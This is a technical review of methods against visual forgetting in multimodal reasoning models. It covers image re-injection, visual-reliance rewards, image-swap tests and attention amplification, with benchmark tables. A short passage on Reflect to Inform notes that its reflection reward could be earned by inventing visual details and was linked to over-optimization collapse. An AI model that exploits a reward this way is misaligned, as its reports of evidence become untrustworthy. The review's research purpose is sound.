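Most of the gain came from the data. Training on caption-based data built from the same problems did no better than skipping the supervised stage, which is good evidence that repeated access to the image while writing the examples mattered. The attention reward added only about a point. A model can also increase this reward by attending less to the image at the start. If attention to the image falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the ratio of later to earlier attention is 0.5, but if it stays at 0.2 throughout, the ratio is 1.

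Besides measuring attention, Jian and colleagues compared the model's next-word predictions with and without the image, which comes closer to measuring how much the model relies on the image. The difference shrank more slowly in Reflection-V than in its base model or OpenVLThinker, another reasoning model built on the same base.

Reflection-V scored 73.3 on MathVista without a second copy of the image, compared with 72.0 for ReGround. The two groups trained on different data, so this doesn't show that either method is better, but it does show that gains of this size don't require a second copy.

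#### Reflection written by the model itself

ReGround and Reflection-V used a larger model to prepare their training examples. *Reflect to Inform* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write its own. The model tried each problem eight times, and the researchers dropped the problems it always got wrong. They then gave it the image, the question and its earlier reasoning, and asked it to add missing details, correct a mistake or recheck the evidence. After training, the model writes such reflections mid-answer without receiving the image again.

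The model's score rose from 68.2 to 71.2 on MathVista and from 76.4 to about 84 on V\*. ReGround reached 83.2 on V\* with a second copy of the image.

The reward for reflection is the weak point because a text-only model decided whether a reflection had gained new information from the image, although it was told in its prompt that it couldn't see the image. An invented detail could therefore earn the reward as easily as a real one. The model being trained could also earn it with a wrong final answer. Performance peaked at about 100 steps of reinforcement learning and collapsed beyond 150. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-optimization and stopped training at 100 steps. Being able to earn the reward by inventing details would make over-optimization more likely.

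They also found that the reflections were less predictable than those of a competing model, and interpreted this as a sign that the reflections contained new visual information. But false details can be unpredictable too. Finding out whether a reflection uses the image or only mentions it requires tests that change the image, which the next section covers.

### Training sustained reliance instead

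*Remember-R1* and *Reflection Anchors* train the model to keep using the image throughout its reasoning, so that it doesn't need to recognize when to look again. They leave inference unchanged, which avoids the delay and interruption of a second look and the risk that looking again too often will overturn a correct answer.

#### Rewarding words, attention and regions

*Remember-R1* adds three rewards to the usual reward for a correct answer. These rewards use 38,657 training problems in which Qwen-VL-Max, a large vision-language model, marked visual keywords and relevant image regions, and people checked the results.

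- The keyword reward increases with the number of listed visual words in the answer, such as "cube" or "leftmost bar". It gives more credit to words that appear late.
- The memory reward compares attention to the image at the end of the answer with attention at the start.
- The region reward measures how much of the image attention falls on the relevant regions, and gives later tokens more weight.

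The researchers tested the rewards on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4 |
| Right answers only | 54.8 |
| All three visual rewards | 57.6 |
| Without the keyword reward | 55.9 |
| Without the memory reward | 56.5 |
| Without the region reward | 55.5 |

The visual rewards added 2.8 points beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. ReGround's experiments did not include this comparison. The memory reward contributed the least, even though it targets visual forgetting most directly. Attention to the image still fell during the answer, but more slowly.

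The keyword reward may also work differently from how the researchers describe it. It encourages the model to repeat visual facts in its text, so later steps can get them from the text instead of the image. That would be useful, but the model would be taking better notes rather than continuing to rely on the image.

The size of the reported gains also depends on the test setup. *Remember-R1* reports a MathVista score of 62.3 for the untrained 7B model, whereas Peng et al., Jian et al. and Lv et al. all list 68.2. The *Remember-R1* group's test setup may explain this difference, as it may explain TVC's low score in the same table. The trained 7B model scores 69.8, which is 7.5 points above the *Remember-R1* baseline but only 1.6 above the baseline in the other three papers.

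#### Rewarding dependence on the image

*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* rewards a difference in predictions instead of attention. Its method, RAPO, selects the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each training answer. At these points, called reflection anchors, it compares the model's predictions with those it makes when it can't attend to the image or to earlier anchors. The model earns a bonus proportional to

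$$\max(e^{H}-2,\,0)\,\sqrt{D}$$

where *H* is the token's entropy in nats and *D* is the difference between the two sets of predictions, averaged over a short window. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so there is no bonus when it has two options or fewer.

Like an entropy trigger, RAPO therefore misses confident mistakes such as the miscounted cups. Training could still help by making an earlier, less certain step depend more on the image.

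The theory behind RAPO concerns a token's effect on all the text that follows, but the bonus covers a window of only three tokens for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and one token, the anchor itself, for the other models. In the 2B model, hiding the image at an anchor affected visual reliance at the next anchor more after RAPO than after ordinary GRPO, so some of the effect extends beyond the window.

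The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.2 | 40.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.6 | 53.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | 39.5 | 42.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.6 | 29.8 | 30.3 |

Without the visual bonus, the 2B model scored 41.5, so the bonus accounts for 1.5 of RAPO's 2.2-point advantage over GRPO. The rest came from training only on uncertain tokens. A bonus ten times as strong caused training to collapse, because a prediction can depend heavily on the image and still be wrong.

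The researchers also compared right and wrong answers from the untrained 2B model. Attention to the image followed a similar course in both, but the difference between predictions with and without the image fell toward zero faster in wrong answers. This supports rewarding the model for depending on the image rather than for attending to it. Other groups' attention results conflict. *Remember-R1* found that attention declined less in right answers, while Deng and colleagues found the opposite.

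A model that keeps relying on the original image tokens still lacks some of what a second copy of the image offers, because the original tokens can't reflect the question or the reasoning. This approach also requires training, so people who can only run a finished model can't use it.

Still, RAPO has the better evidence for long answers. Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking writes about 6,000 tokens per answer, more than ten times as many as ReGround does. RAPO raised the model's average on the four reasoning benchmarks from 40.4 with ordinary GRPO to 44.0, but made almost no difference on the two general ones. The researchers did not test whether replaying the image would improve the trained model further. After VAPO, which also trains models to keep track of visual facts, replaying the image did not raise average scores, although those answers were much shorter.

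## Whether a model that says it is looking again uses the image

Suppose a model has written that there are three cups on a table, and continues, "Let me check the image again. Yes, three cups." It may have counted the cups again, or it may have copied the number from its own text. Both would produce the same words. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the image at that moment, or block the model's access to it, and see whether the answer changes.

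### How often models write such phrases

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked two kinds of reflection in the reasoning of several models: visual reflection, which questions what the image shows, and verbal reflection, which questions the reasoning itself. They divided each reasoning chain into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label the reflections. On MathVista, verbal reflection was most frequent midway through the chain, while visual reflection declined steadily. QVQ-72B-Preview produced more of both kinds than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which isn't a reasoning model.

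The decline is consistent with visual forgetting, but a model may also mention the image less because it has finished reading it. The researchers then hid the decisive part of each image behind a mosaic. The models wrote more reflections of both kinds but were still poor at declining to answer. A model can therefore express doubt about an image without acting on it.

### Swapping the image

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, directly tested whether such phrases lead a model to look at the image again. In their test, VisualSwap, a model reasons about an image and reaches an answer. The researchers then replace the image with a similar one that has a different answer, add "Wait, let me check the figure again" and a few more words to the model's text, and let the model continue.

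The dataset contains 800 image pairs, 200 each from MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Annotators used an image generator to alter one decisive detail, such as the size of an angle or the color of a cube. Five volunteers checked 50 pairs each and spotted every difference.

After the swap, the model reprocesses the whole sequence with the new image. It has full access to that image, and the only trace of the old one is in the reasoning text. The table shows the percentage of answers that are correct for the new image.

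| Model | Instruction-tuned: new image alone | Instruction-tuned: after swap | Reasoning: new image alone | Reasoning: after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5 | 46.6 | 75.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 72.5 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.5 | 61.8 | 81.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 82.8 | 61.3 | 84.4 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 57.0 | 29.0 | 76.0 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 46.3 | 21.4 | 65.4 | 27.4 |

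Every model did much worse after the swap, and the reasoning variants lost 1.5 to 2.6 times as many points as their instruction-tuned counterparts. Shi and colleagues report slightly larger losses, of up to 60 points, but the baseline in their main results matches the models' scores on the original images, not the new ones.

Training a model to reason doesn't always make this worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 20.1 points, while two reasoning models built on it, OpenVLThinker and VL-Rethinker, lost 18.9 and 23.8.

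The errors suggest the models were answering from their own text. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B had solved 675 of the problems with the original image, and after the swap it got 447 of them wrong. It was wrong both before and after in 80 other cases, and repeated the same mistake in 72 of those. The more of its reasoning the researchers kept, the worse it did. On MathVista it scored 91.0 with the new image alone, 75.0 with the first quarter of the old reasoning, and 29.5 with all of it.

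Even when the new image was completely unrelated, the same model remarked on the change or revised its answer in only 35.6% of cases, according to a language model that judged the responses.

#### Reflections the models wrote themselves

The researchers had added the reflective sentence themselves, so the failure could be a reaction to unfamiliar text. To check, they also swapped the image where a model had written a reflective expression, such as "wait", on its own. These expressions appeared in 93% to 97% of the reasoning models' answers, but the instruction-tuned models needed a system prompt to produce them.

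| Swap at | 8B, instruction-tuned | 8B, reasoning | 235B, instruction-tuned | 235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | 46.6 | 36.6 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Model's own reflection | 34.9 | 35.2 | 53.1 | 35.3 |

Accuracy was lower or nearly the same, so the added sentence did not cause the failure. But "wait" can introduce doubt about algebra as easily as about the image, so this check covers reflection in general more than explicit claims to look again.

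### A request from the user

The most effective remedy was a new user message asking the model to check the image. Shi and colleagues also tested parts of this remedy separately.

| After the swap | 8B, instruction-tuned | 8B, reasoning | 235B, instruction-tuned | 235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective sentence in the model's own text | 46.6 | 36.6 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Warning of an image mismatch in the model's own text | 48.4 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 47.8 |
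| Empty user message | 48.6 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 37.9 |
| User request to check the image | 58.2 | 67.5 | 77.9 | 85.4 |

The largest reasoning model recovered completely, judged against its score of 84.4 with the new image alone. It could use the new image despite the old reasoning, but saying it would check the image did not make it do so. Neither a new turn nor a strongly worded warning was enough alone.

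Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which rose more after the user's request than after the model's own sentence, but from a lower starting point. In the four layers they report for the 235B reasoning model, attention to the image after the model's own sentence reached 77% to 99% of its level after the user's request. A gap that small seems unlikely to explain the difference between 34.1% and 85.4% accuracy, although the attention figures cover only 100 cases. Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens helped the 8B models, by 7.9 points for the instruction-tuned version and 18.2 for the reasoning version, so attention explains part of the failure.

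These results come from open models. The interfaces to closed models don't let researchers add text to an unfinished answer, so Shi and colleagues could test only the user request on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model scored 86.1 with the request and 88.5 without any swap. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, three frontier systems favored the image over a conflicting rationale, so the strongest current models may be less prone to this failure.

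### What the model uses instead

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, used the same image pairs to find out which part of the earlier reasoning makes a model keep its old answer. They tested 16 models, and included a pair only if the model could answer correctly for each image separately. They then showed the model one image along with the reasoning it had written about the other.

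In a control experiment on four Qwen3-VL models, researchers replaced reflective sentences such as "let me check the figure again" with "Let me continue the reasoning." The share of answers that matched the current image changed by at most 0.8 points. In these models, at least, saying that they would look again had almost no effect on whether they used the image.

The content of the earlier reasoning had a large effect. Fan and colleagues removed either the sentences containing evidence or a similar amount of other text, then had the model continue.

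| Earlier reasoning | Answer fits the current image | Answer fits the old image | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14.3% | 78.8% | 8.4% |
| Other text removed | 15.8% | 77.1% | 8.6% |
| Evidence removed | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.5% |

Removing only the stated final answer had little effect on which of the two answers the models preferred. So the models were relying on the written observations, not simply repeating a conclusion. Fan and colleagues call this reliance a textual shortcut. Reversing the order of the evidence sentences weakened the shortcut slightly, raising the share of current-image answers by 5.8 points.

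Their definition of evidence is very broad, though. It includes any sentence with a number, a word such as "line" or "red", or a connective such as "so" or "because". Few sentences in a geometry solution would fall outside it. There may therefore have been too little comparison text to match the length of the evidence, in which case some of the difference would come from removing more of the reasoning.

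#### After a model corrects itself

Some models did switch to the answer for the current image. Fan and colleagues removed the evidence from this corrected reasoning, left the image and the old reasoning in place, and had the model continue. The share of answers that fit the old image rose from 9.8% to 69.0%. In a control without the old reasoning, it rose only from 1.3% to 7.2%.

In the kitchen example, a model might first write that there are three cups and then correct itself to four. If someone deletes the second count, the model tends to return to three, even though the photograph still shows four. The correction depended more on the text of the second count than on the image. So a correct final answer doesn't prove that the model has stopped relying on what it wrote earlier.

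#### Ordinary mistakes

Images don't normally change in the middle of an answer, so Fan and colleagues also looked at errors that four Qwen3-VL models made on unaltered benchmarks. They asked each model to re-examine the image, with and without its faulty reasoning in the context.

| Share of errors corrected | With the faulty reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruction-tuned | 34.7% | 52.9% |
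| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, instruction-tuned | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 25.6% | 52.0% |

Keeping a misreading in the context made the model much less likely to correct it. This is the most relevant result for re-injection, because correcting misreadings is one of the main purposes of a second look.

### Blocking access to the old reasoning

Fan and colleagues propose a mitigation called Fresh-State Attention Firewall (FSAF), which adds a user message asking for an answer based only on the current image. In every layer, it prevents this message and the new answer from attending to the old reasoning. The question and the image come before the old reasoning, so their hidden states contain nothing from it.

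The firewall has to cover the message as well as the new answer. When the researchers applied it only to the new answer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model gave the old answer 35.2 points less often, but its share of current-image answers also fell by 2.6 points. They explain that the message's tokens can carry information from the old reasoning into the new answer.

Across five Qwen models, the firewall raised the share of answers that fit the current image from 35.3% to 53.6% and cut the share that fit the old image from 39.2% to 3.7%. The effect depended on what the model had answered without the firewall.

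| Answer without the firewall | Cases | Correct with the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the current image | 625 | 82.4% |
| Fits the old image | 696 | 38.5% |
| Fits neither | 469 | 37.7% |

The firewall therefore gained about 445 correct answers and lost 110. But 53.6% is surprisingly low, because the models had answered all of these questions correctly when they saw the current image without any old reasoning, and a model that can't attend to the old reasoning is in nearly the same position. The message also told models to be concise, and the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have cut the reasoning models off before they reached an answer. With the firewall, about 63% of the 8B reasoning model's answers fit neither image. A comparison with the simpler method of deleting the old reasoning and asking again would show whether the firewall adds anything.

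#### Where the two swap studies disagree

Fan and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a new user message alone. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the message raised the share of answers matching the current image by 3.0 points, which is within the margin of error, and the share matching the old image by 19.5 points. These figures come from automatic matching rules. Shi and colleagues did not report results for a user request with that model.

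The results are easier to reconcile for the 8B reasoning model of Qwen3-VL, which both groups tested. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it gave the old answer in 56.2% of cases when it continued its own text, but in 7.0% when the question came in a new user turn. With the new turn, it gave the current answer in 22.6% of cases, so about 70% of its responses fit neither image. If many of those responses were unfinished, the new turn may have helped more than the score reflects.

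The groups also disagree about the effect of model size. Shi and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better protected, while Fan and colleagues found that larger models switched to the current image more often in every family they compared. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. In the VisualSwap results, the instruction-tuned 235B model scored higher after the swap than the 8B model (61.3 against 46.6), but its accuracy before the swap was also higher.

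### When the image still affects the answer

The swap tests change the image after the reasoning is complete. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of intervention at various points during generation, mostly in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

**Attention knockout** stops chosen tokens from attending to the image by setting their attention scores for image tokens to minus infinity. Earlier text keeps its stored keys and values, so this test is less disruptive than the one by Sun and colleagues, who cleared the cache.

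When the model had to answer a counting question immediately, blocking the question tokens' access to the image lowered its score, but blocking the answer tokens' access did not. When the model reasoned step by step, the answer tokens needed the image too. On a set of 50 synthetic scenes, blocking their access from the start of the answer lowered the score by 24 to 28 points, depending on how the researchers ran the model. Blocking it after 32 tokens lowered the score by about two-thirds as much as blocking it after the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens had only a small effect. These answers were limited to 120 words.

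The loss depended on what information the text already contained. If the prompt listed the color, shape and position of every object, knockout did no harm, even though the list didn't include the count. But knockout still did harm on questions about color when the list left out the colors.

**Image-KV swaps** replace the stored keys and values of the image tokens with those from another image. In this test, the model first wrote which quarter of a scene contained a particular object, then had to count the objects of one color in that quarter. Some of those objects were recolored in the second image, which changed the count. Before the model had written down the colors it needed, the swap moved its answers toward the second image's count, and knockout lowered accuracy. After it had written them down, neither had a noticeable effect.

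This is good evidence for the note-taking account. It also explains why VisualSwap is such a hard test, since the swap comes after the model has written everything down. However, Osaka and colleagues ran the before-and-after comparison on only one model and only with synthetic scenes, and they caution that the model may already have its answer by the time it finishes writing the colors.

Fixed-prefix replay tests whether only the visible text matters. The researchers had the model reprocess the first 64 tokens of an answer, with the question tokens either allowed to attend to the image or blocked from doing so. They then measured accuracy with and without knockout for the rest of the answer.

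| How the model originally wrote the 64 tokens | Question can attend to the image during replay | Accuracy without knockout | Accuracy with knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question had image access | Yes | 87% | 81% |
| Question had image access | No | 80% | 66% |
| Question had no image access | Yes | 83% | 67% |
| Question had no image access | No | 69% | 33% |

With identical text, knockout lowered the score by 6 points in the first row and 14 in the second, and the gap was wider for the other set of prefixes. The effect of knockout therefore depends on more than the wording, which fits the relay through question tokens that Li and colleagues found with video. A rule that triggers another look based on wording alone would miss this difference.

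### Correcting the notes

If the model is going to rely on its text, another option is to correct that text. The method in *Journey Before Destination* (2025) detects reasoning steps that don't match the image and generates them again. In the kitchen example, such a method would try to replace "three cups" with "four cups" before later steps build on the wrong number. This fits the evidence on textual shortcuts better than adding the image again and hoping that the model will use it to correct what it has already written.

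The approach depends on the checker reading the image correctly, and one with the same blind spots as the model would miss the same mistake. If the faulty reasoning stays in the context while the model rewrites the step, the results on ordinary mistakes suggest that the model may well repeat it.

### Access and use in re-injection

Inserting the image again gives the model access to it but doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. In VisualSwap, the models had full access to the new image and still answered from old text most of the time. A second copy placed late in an answer might do better, because it is closer to the text being generated and its tokens can attend to the reasoning so far. In the experiment that compared replay with a focus prompt, the copy also came in a user message. It is more plausible that the user message accounted for part of the benefit because a user's request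 worked in VisualSwap.

None of the three intervention studies tested a model with re-injection. Osaka and colleagues list TVC and MemVR among the methods their comparisons could help evaluate, but did not test them. In other work, ReGround's text-only control shows that the second copy improves its scores, and Zhang and colleagues blocked attention and tried blank images in a setup that inserts a copy before the answer. The Reflection-V paper compares predictions with and without the image, though its method inserts no copy. These tests measure whether visual input helps on average, not whether a model will follow a second copy that contradicts what it has already written.

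A swap test could measure whether a model uses the image when it says it is looking again. While the model reasons about a photograph of three cups, the tester would replace the photograph with one showing four and re-inject a copy of the new one. If the model still answers three, it did not pick up the change on its second look. Repeating the test without the re-injected copy would show how much the copy adds. Running both versions of the test within the model's own turn would rule out the effect of a new user message.

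## Re-injection compared with amplifying attention to the original image tokens

If the model merely gives the original image tokens too little weight, raising their attention scores is a simpler remedy than re-injection. Attention amplification adds no tokens, doesn't interrupt the text and usually needs no training. Re-injection is worth using only if it does something amplification can't, or does the same thing better.

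### PAI and the size of the boost

Much of this work goes back to PAI ("pay attention to image"), which Liu, Zheng and Chen introduced in *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024). Before the softmax, PAI raises the score *s* of every image token in proportion to its absolute size:

$$s' = s + \alpha\,|s|$$

With α at 0.5, an attention score of 2 becomes 3, which multiplies the token's weight by *e*, about 2.7, before normalization. Adding an exact copy of the image would only double the weight, since it is equivalent to adding ln 2 to each score.

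A copy boosts every patch equally, whereas PAI boosts each patch in proportion to the absolute value of its score. A score of 4 gains 2, which multiplies the weight by 7.4. A score of 0 gains nothing, and a score of −2 rises to −1. Among patches with positive scores, PAI therefore widens the existing differences in a head's attention. If a head concentrates on the kettle when the question is about the cups, PAI makes it concentrate on the kettle even more. Attention sinks among the image tokens could get some of the largest boosts if their scores are large and positive.

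PAI's second component, contrastive decoding, runs the model again without the image and penalizes words that the text alone supports. This adds computation and doesn't change attention, so it matters whether a reported PAI score includes it.

### Choosing which image tokens to amplify

VAF (visual amplification fusion, 2025) raises attention to the image and lowers attention to the instruction text, but only in a few middle layers. TARAC (2025) sums the attention from earlier words in the answer to each image token and strengthens the tokens with the highest totals. If that earlier attention was on the wrong part of the image, TARAC will tend to keep it there.

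*Tell Model Where to Look* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vision-guided attention (VGA), which finds the right patches without relying on the model's attention. VGA applies the model's output head to the final hidden state of each image token, which gives a probability for every word at every patch. For a question about cups, the probabilities of "cup" across the patches, scaled to sum to one, form a map *G* of where the cups seem to be. On 500 photographs, these maps matched object outlines better than LLaVA-1.5-7B's own attention did.

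VGA then adds the map to the attention weights *a* after the softmax, with a strength β of 0.2 by default:

$$\hat a_i = a_i + \beta\,G_i \qquad\text{which changes the head's output to}\qquad \hat z = z + \beta \sum_i G_i v_i$$

The weights now sum to 1.2, because the text keeps all the weight it had and the image gets an additional 0.2. In a head that gives the image 3% of its attention, the share rises to 0.23/1.2, or 19%. A further step reduces the boost in heads that already specialize in the image. The second formula is close to feature injection, because it adds a weighted sum of image vectors to what the layer has computed. Unlike MemVR's projector outputs, these vectors are the layer's own stored values, which the model has learned to use at that depth.

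It's less clear whether the map needs to be accurate. On questions about objects that were in the image, VGA was right 88.5% of the time even when its map barely overlapped the object, compared with 87.1% when it spread the boost evenly over the image. Zhao and colleagues suggest that image tokens also carry information from other patches, so the best token to attend to may not be one that covers the object.

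Captioning involves no single object to look for, so VGA starts with the patches whose predicted words are most definite, then lowers the weight of patches the caption has already described. Removing the second step lowered CHAIR-S further, from 29.8 to 22.2, but it also lowered recall from 70.4% to 65.0%, so the model was making fewer mistakes partly by describing less.

### Amplifying only at some steps

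PAI and VAF apply the same strength at every word. Two methods from 2026 vary it.

#### Uncertain tokens in deep layers

*See Only When Needed* introduces context-aware attention intervention (CAI). CAI keeps the form of PAI's formula but replaces α with a separate coefficient for each image token:

$$s_i' = s_i + w_i\,|s_i|, \qquad w_i = \sigma\bigl(\cos(h, v_i)\bigr)$$

Here *h* is the current token's hidden state at the lowest layer, $v_i$ is the image token and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The token "cup", for example, is meant to boost the patches showing cups.

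The formula favors related patches only mildly, so CAI differs from PAI mainly in when it acts. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $w_i$ lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A patch unrelated to the word, with a cosine of 0, still gets 0.5, while a related patch with a cosine of 0.4 gets 0.6. If both start with a score of 2, the boost multiplies their weights by 2.7 and 3.3.

It acts only in the deepest layers, and only when the entropy of the previous layer's provisional prediction is above a threshold of about 0.1. In the best setting for LLaVA-1.5, it starts at layer 27 of 32. The threshold is low. If the entropy is in nats, a prediction that gives one word 98% and another 2% has an entropy of about 0.1. Even so, in one of the paper's examples, LLaVA mentions a plane that isn't in the picture, and the entropy never rises above the threshold.

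*See Only When Needed* tests the attention changes of PAI and CAI on LLaVA-1.5, with and without contrastive decoding. CHAIR-S comes from captions of up to 128 tokens, and the POPE scores match the average for A-OKVQA images.

| | CHAIR-S | POPE | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 56.6 | 74.8 | 89.6 |
| PAI, attention only | 54.8 | 74.6 | 91.0 |
| CAI, attention only | 43.6 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
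| PAI with contrastive decoding | 54.0 | 75.8 | 123.6 |
| CAI with contrastive decoding | 39.6 | 83.7 | 131.3 |

On captions, CAI's attention change clearly beats PAI's and adds almost no overhead. But the paper has no run that amplifies attention in the same deep layers without the uncertainty test, so the gain could come from the choice of layers alone. The best choice of layers is also disputed. VGA operates in the lower half of the layers in most of the models it was built for, and when Zhao and colleagues extended it to the upper layers, CHAIR-S, which measures hallucination, rose from 29.8 to 32.6.

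#### A strength for each word

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVAA*, start from an experiment on 200 images. They multiplied LLaVA-NeXT-7B's image scores by a fixed 1.2, had the model describe each image, and asked GPT-5-mini to mark the hallucinated words. The boost removed many hallucinations but left others and introduced new ones. Raising it to 1.6 removed most of the hallucinations that the 1.2 boost had left. They conclude that one strength can be too weak for some words and too strong for others, even in the same description.

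The experiment compares whole descriptions, and changing the strength changes the wording. A hallucinated bench counts as resolved if the new description never mentions a bench, so a resolved case doesn't always mean that the model processed the image more accurately.

Their method, SAVAA, estimates after each word how likely it was to be a hallucination, and uses this to set the strength for the next word:

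$$\text{risk}_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\alpha \bar H_t + (1-\alpha)(1-G_t)}{\gamma},\,1\right), \qquad m_{t+1} = 1 + (m_{\max}-1)\,\text{risk}_t$$

Here $\bar H_t$ is the normalized entropy, and $G_t$ is the highest probability that any image token gives to the word, found with the output head as in VGA. The model then multiplies its image scores by *m*. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, α and γ are both 0.5 and the maximum *m* is 1.1. If the model writes "cup" with an entropy of 0.1 and a support of 0.6 from the image, the weighted sum is 0.25, the risk is 0.5 and the next word gets a factor of 1.05. Unlike CAI, SAVAA can react to a confident hallucination because it includes $G_t$, but only after the model has written the word. SAVAA also divides the scores of the prompt's text by a fixed factor, which is 1.7 for this model.

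With these settings, any word that no image token supports has a risk of 1, whatever its entropy. That probably includes many harmless function words, so the strength may not vary much. One ablation suggests that the variation matters little. Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest probability with the average over all image tokens. These averages sum to one across the vocabulary, so they can't be large for more than a few words, and the strength should be almost constant. Yet CHAIR-S hardly changed in LLaVA-NeXT-7B (28.8 to 29.4) and InternVL3.5-8B (34.4 to 34.6), and it improved in Qwen3-VL-8B (46.0 to 43.2). A run with a fixed strength and the same text suppression would show whether the variation matters, but the ablations don't include one.

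Much of the reduction in hallucination comes from the text suppression. Alone, it lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's CHAIR-S from 33.8 to 31.6. With the suppression factor cut to 1.1 and the image boost still on, CHAIR-S was 35.4, worse than the unmodified model's score.

Multiplying scores can also lower an image token's weight when its score is negative, which PAI avoids by using the absolute value. For example, a factor of 1.1 turns a score of −2 into −2.2 and reduces that token's weight by 18%. Dividing a negative text score brings it closer to zero and gives that text more weight. Whether SAVAA raises the image's attention share therefore depends on the signs of the scores, and the paper doesn't report the share.

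### Where uniform amplification fails

The clearest failures are on POPE. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested five versions of each model on questions from three image sets. The table covers the "popular" questions, in which the objects absent from the image are common elsewhere in the image set. Each cell gives accuracy, with precision and recall in parentheses. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms.

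| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 86.0 (81.8 / 93.8) | 88.5 (86.6 / 91.4) | 82.9 (77.6 / 92.6) |
| PAI | 84.1 (78.8 / 95.1) | 88.5 (85.8 / 92.6) | 81.3 (75.2 / 93.5) |
| VAF | 84.6 (78.9 / 95.9) | 87.1 (83.5 / 93.1) | 82.8 (76.5 / 95.2) |
| VGA | 83.5 (78.9 / 93.2) | 87.5 (85.0 / 91.3) | 83.3 (77.3 / 94.5) |
| SAVAA | 86.0 (81.9 / 93.8) | 88.4 (86.6 / 91.0) | 82.6 (76.3 / 94.9) |

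In all three models, PAI and VAF raise recall and lower precision because they make the model more inclined to say "yes". Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so we can use accuracy and recall to calculate how often the model wrongly confirms an absent object. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, this rate rises from 21.8% to 27.0% with PAI and 26.6% with VAF, while PAI raises recall by only 1.3 points. Accuracy stays the same with PAI in Qwen3-VL-8B and with VAF in InternVL3.5-8B, because the gains on present objects and losses on absent ones cancel out.

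The drop in score also grows as the absent objects become harder to rule out. PAI lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score by 1.0 point when the absent objects were random, 1.9 when they were popular, and 3.0 when they were objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture.

A plausible reason is that no single patch can show that an object is absent. If someone asks about a fork that isn't in the kitchen photograph, the evidence is that none of the patches match. Boosting every patch strengthens those that look vaguely like a fork or suggest a kitchen. The VGA experiments fit this explanation. VGA's maps put 42% of their weight on the more informative parts of the image when the object was absent, compared with 64% when it was present. Zhao and colleagues found that directing attention to empty background helped the model answer "no", whereas directing it to the richest regions made the model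 more likely to confirm objects that weren't there.

SAVAA keeps its accuracy on POPE mostly because its image boost is off when the model answers. The boost depends on a risk estimated from the previous word, and on POPE the answer is the first word. With only the text suppression active, InternVL3.5-8B's recall still rose by 2.3 points and its precision fell by 1.3, so weakening the text can also make a model lean toward "yes".

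#### When the lean helps

Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result with an 8B version of LLaVA-NeXT. On the popular questions, PAI raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.0% and VAF raised it to 86.6%. The two results can both be right, because this model answered "no" too often and a push toward "yes" improved its accuracy. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that it originally answered "yes" for only about 77% of present objects and about 6% of absent ones. With VAF, the two rates rose to about 82% and 9%.

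In the same tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B already confirmed about 95% of present objects, and PAI and VAF lowered its accuracy by 0.9 and 2.3 points, respectively. However, PAI improved the 13B version, which also strongly favored "yes". A change in POPE accuracy still clearly depends on whether the model already favored "yes" or "no", and accuracy reported without precision and recall doesn't show this.

#### Captions

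A pattern similar to the lean toward "yes" appears in open-ended text. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes image descriptions, all three models tested by Zhang, Liu and colleagues mentioned slightly more of the objects in the picture when using PAI, and also hallucinated in more of their descriptions. For InternVL3.5-8B, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination rose from 62.2% to 66.0%.

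PAI worsened the CHAIR-S scores of LLaVA-NeXT-7B (33.8 to 39.6) and InternVL3.5-8B (41.4 to 45.6) but improved that of Qwen3-VL-8B (58.8 to 53.6). SAVAA improved all three scores, lowering them by 5.0 to 12.8 points. However, the researchers tuned SAVAA for each model on 500 separate CHAIR images and ran the other methods with published default settings, some of which came from older models. Their version of PAI also included mild contrastive decoding.

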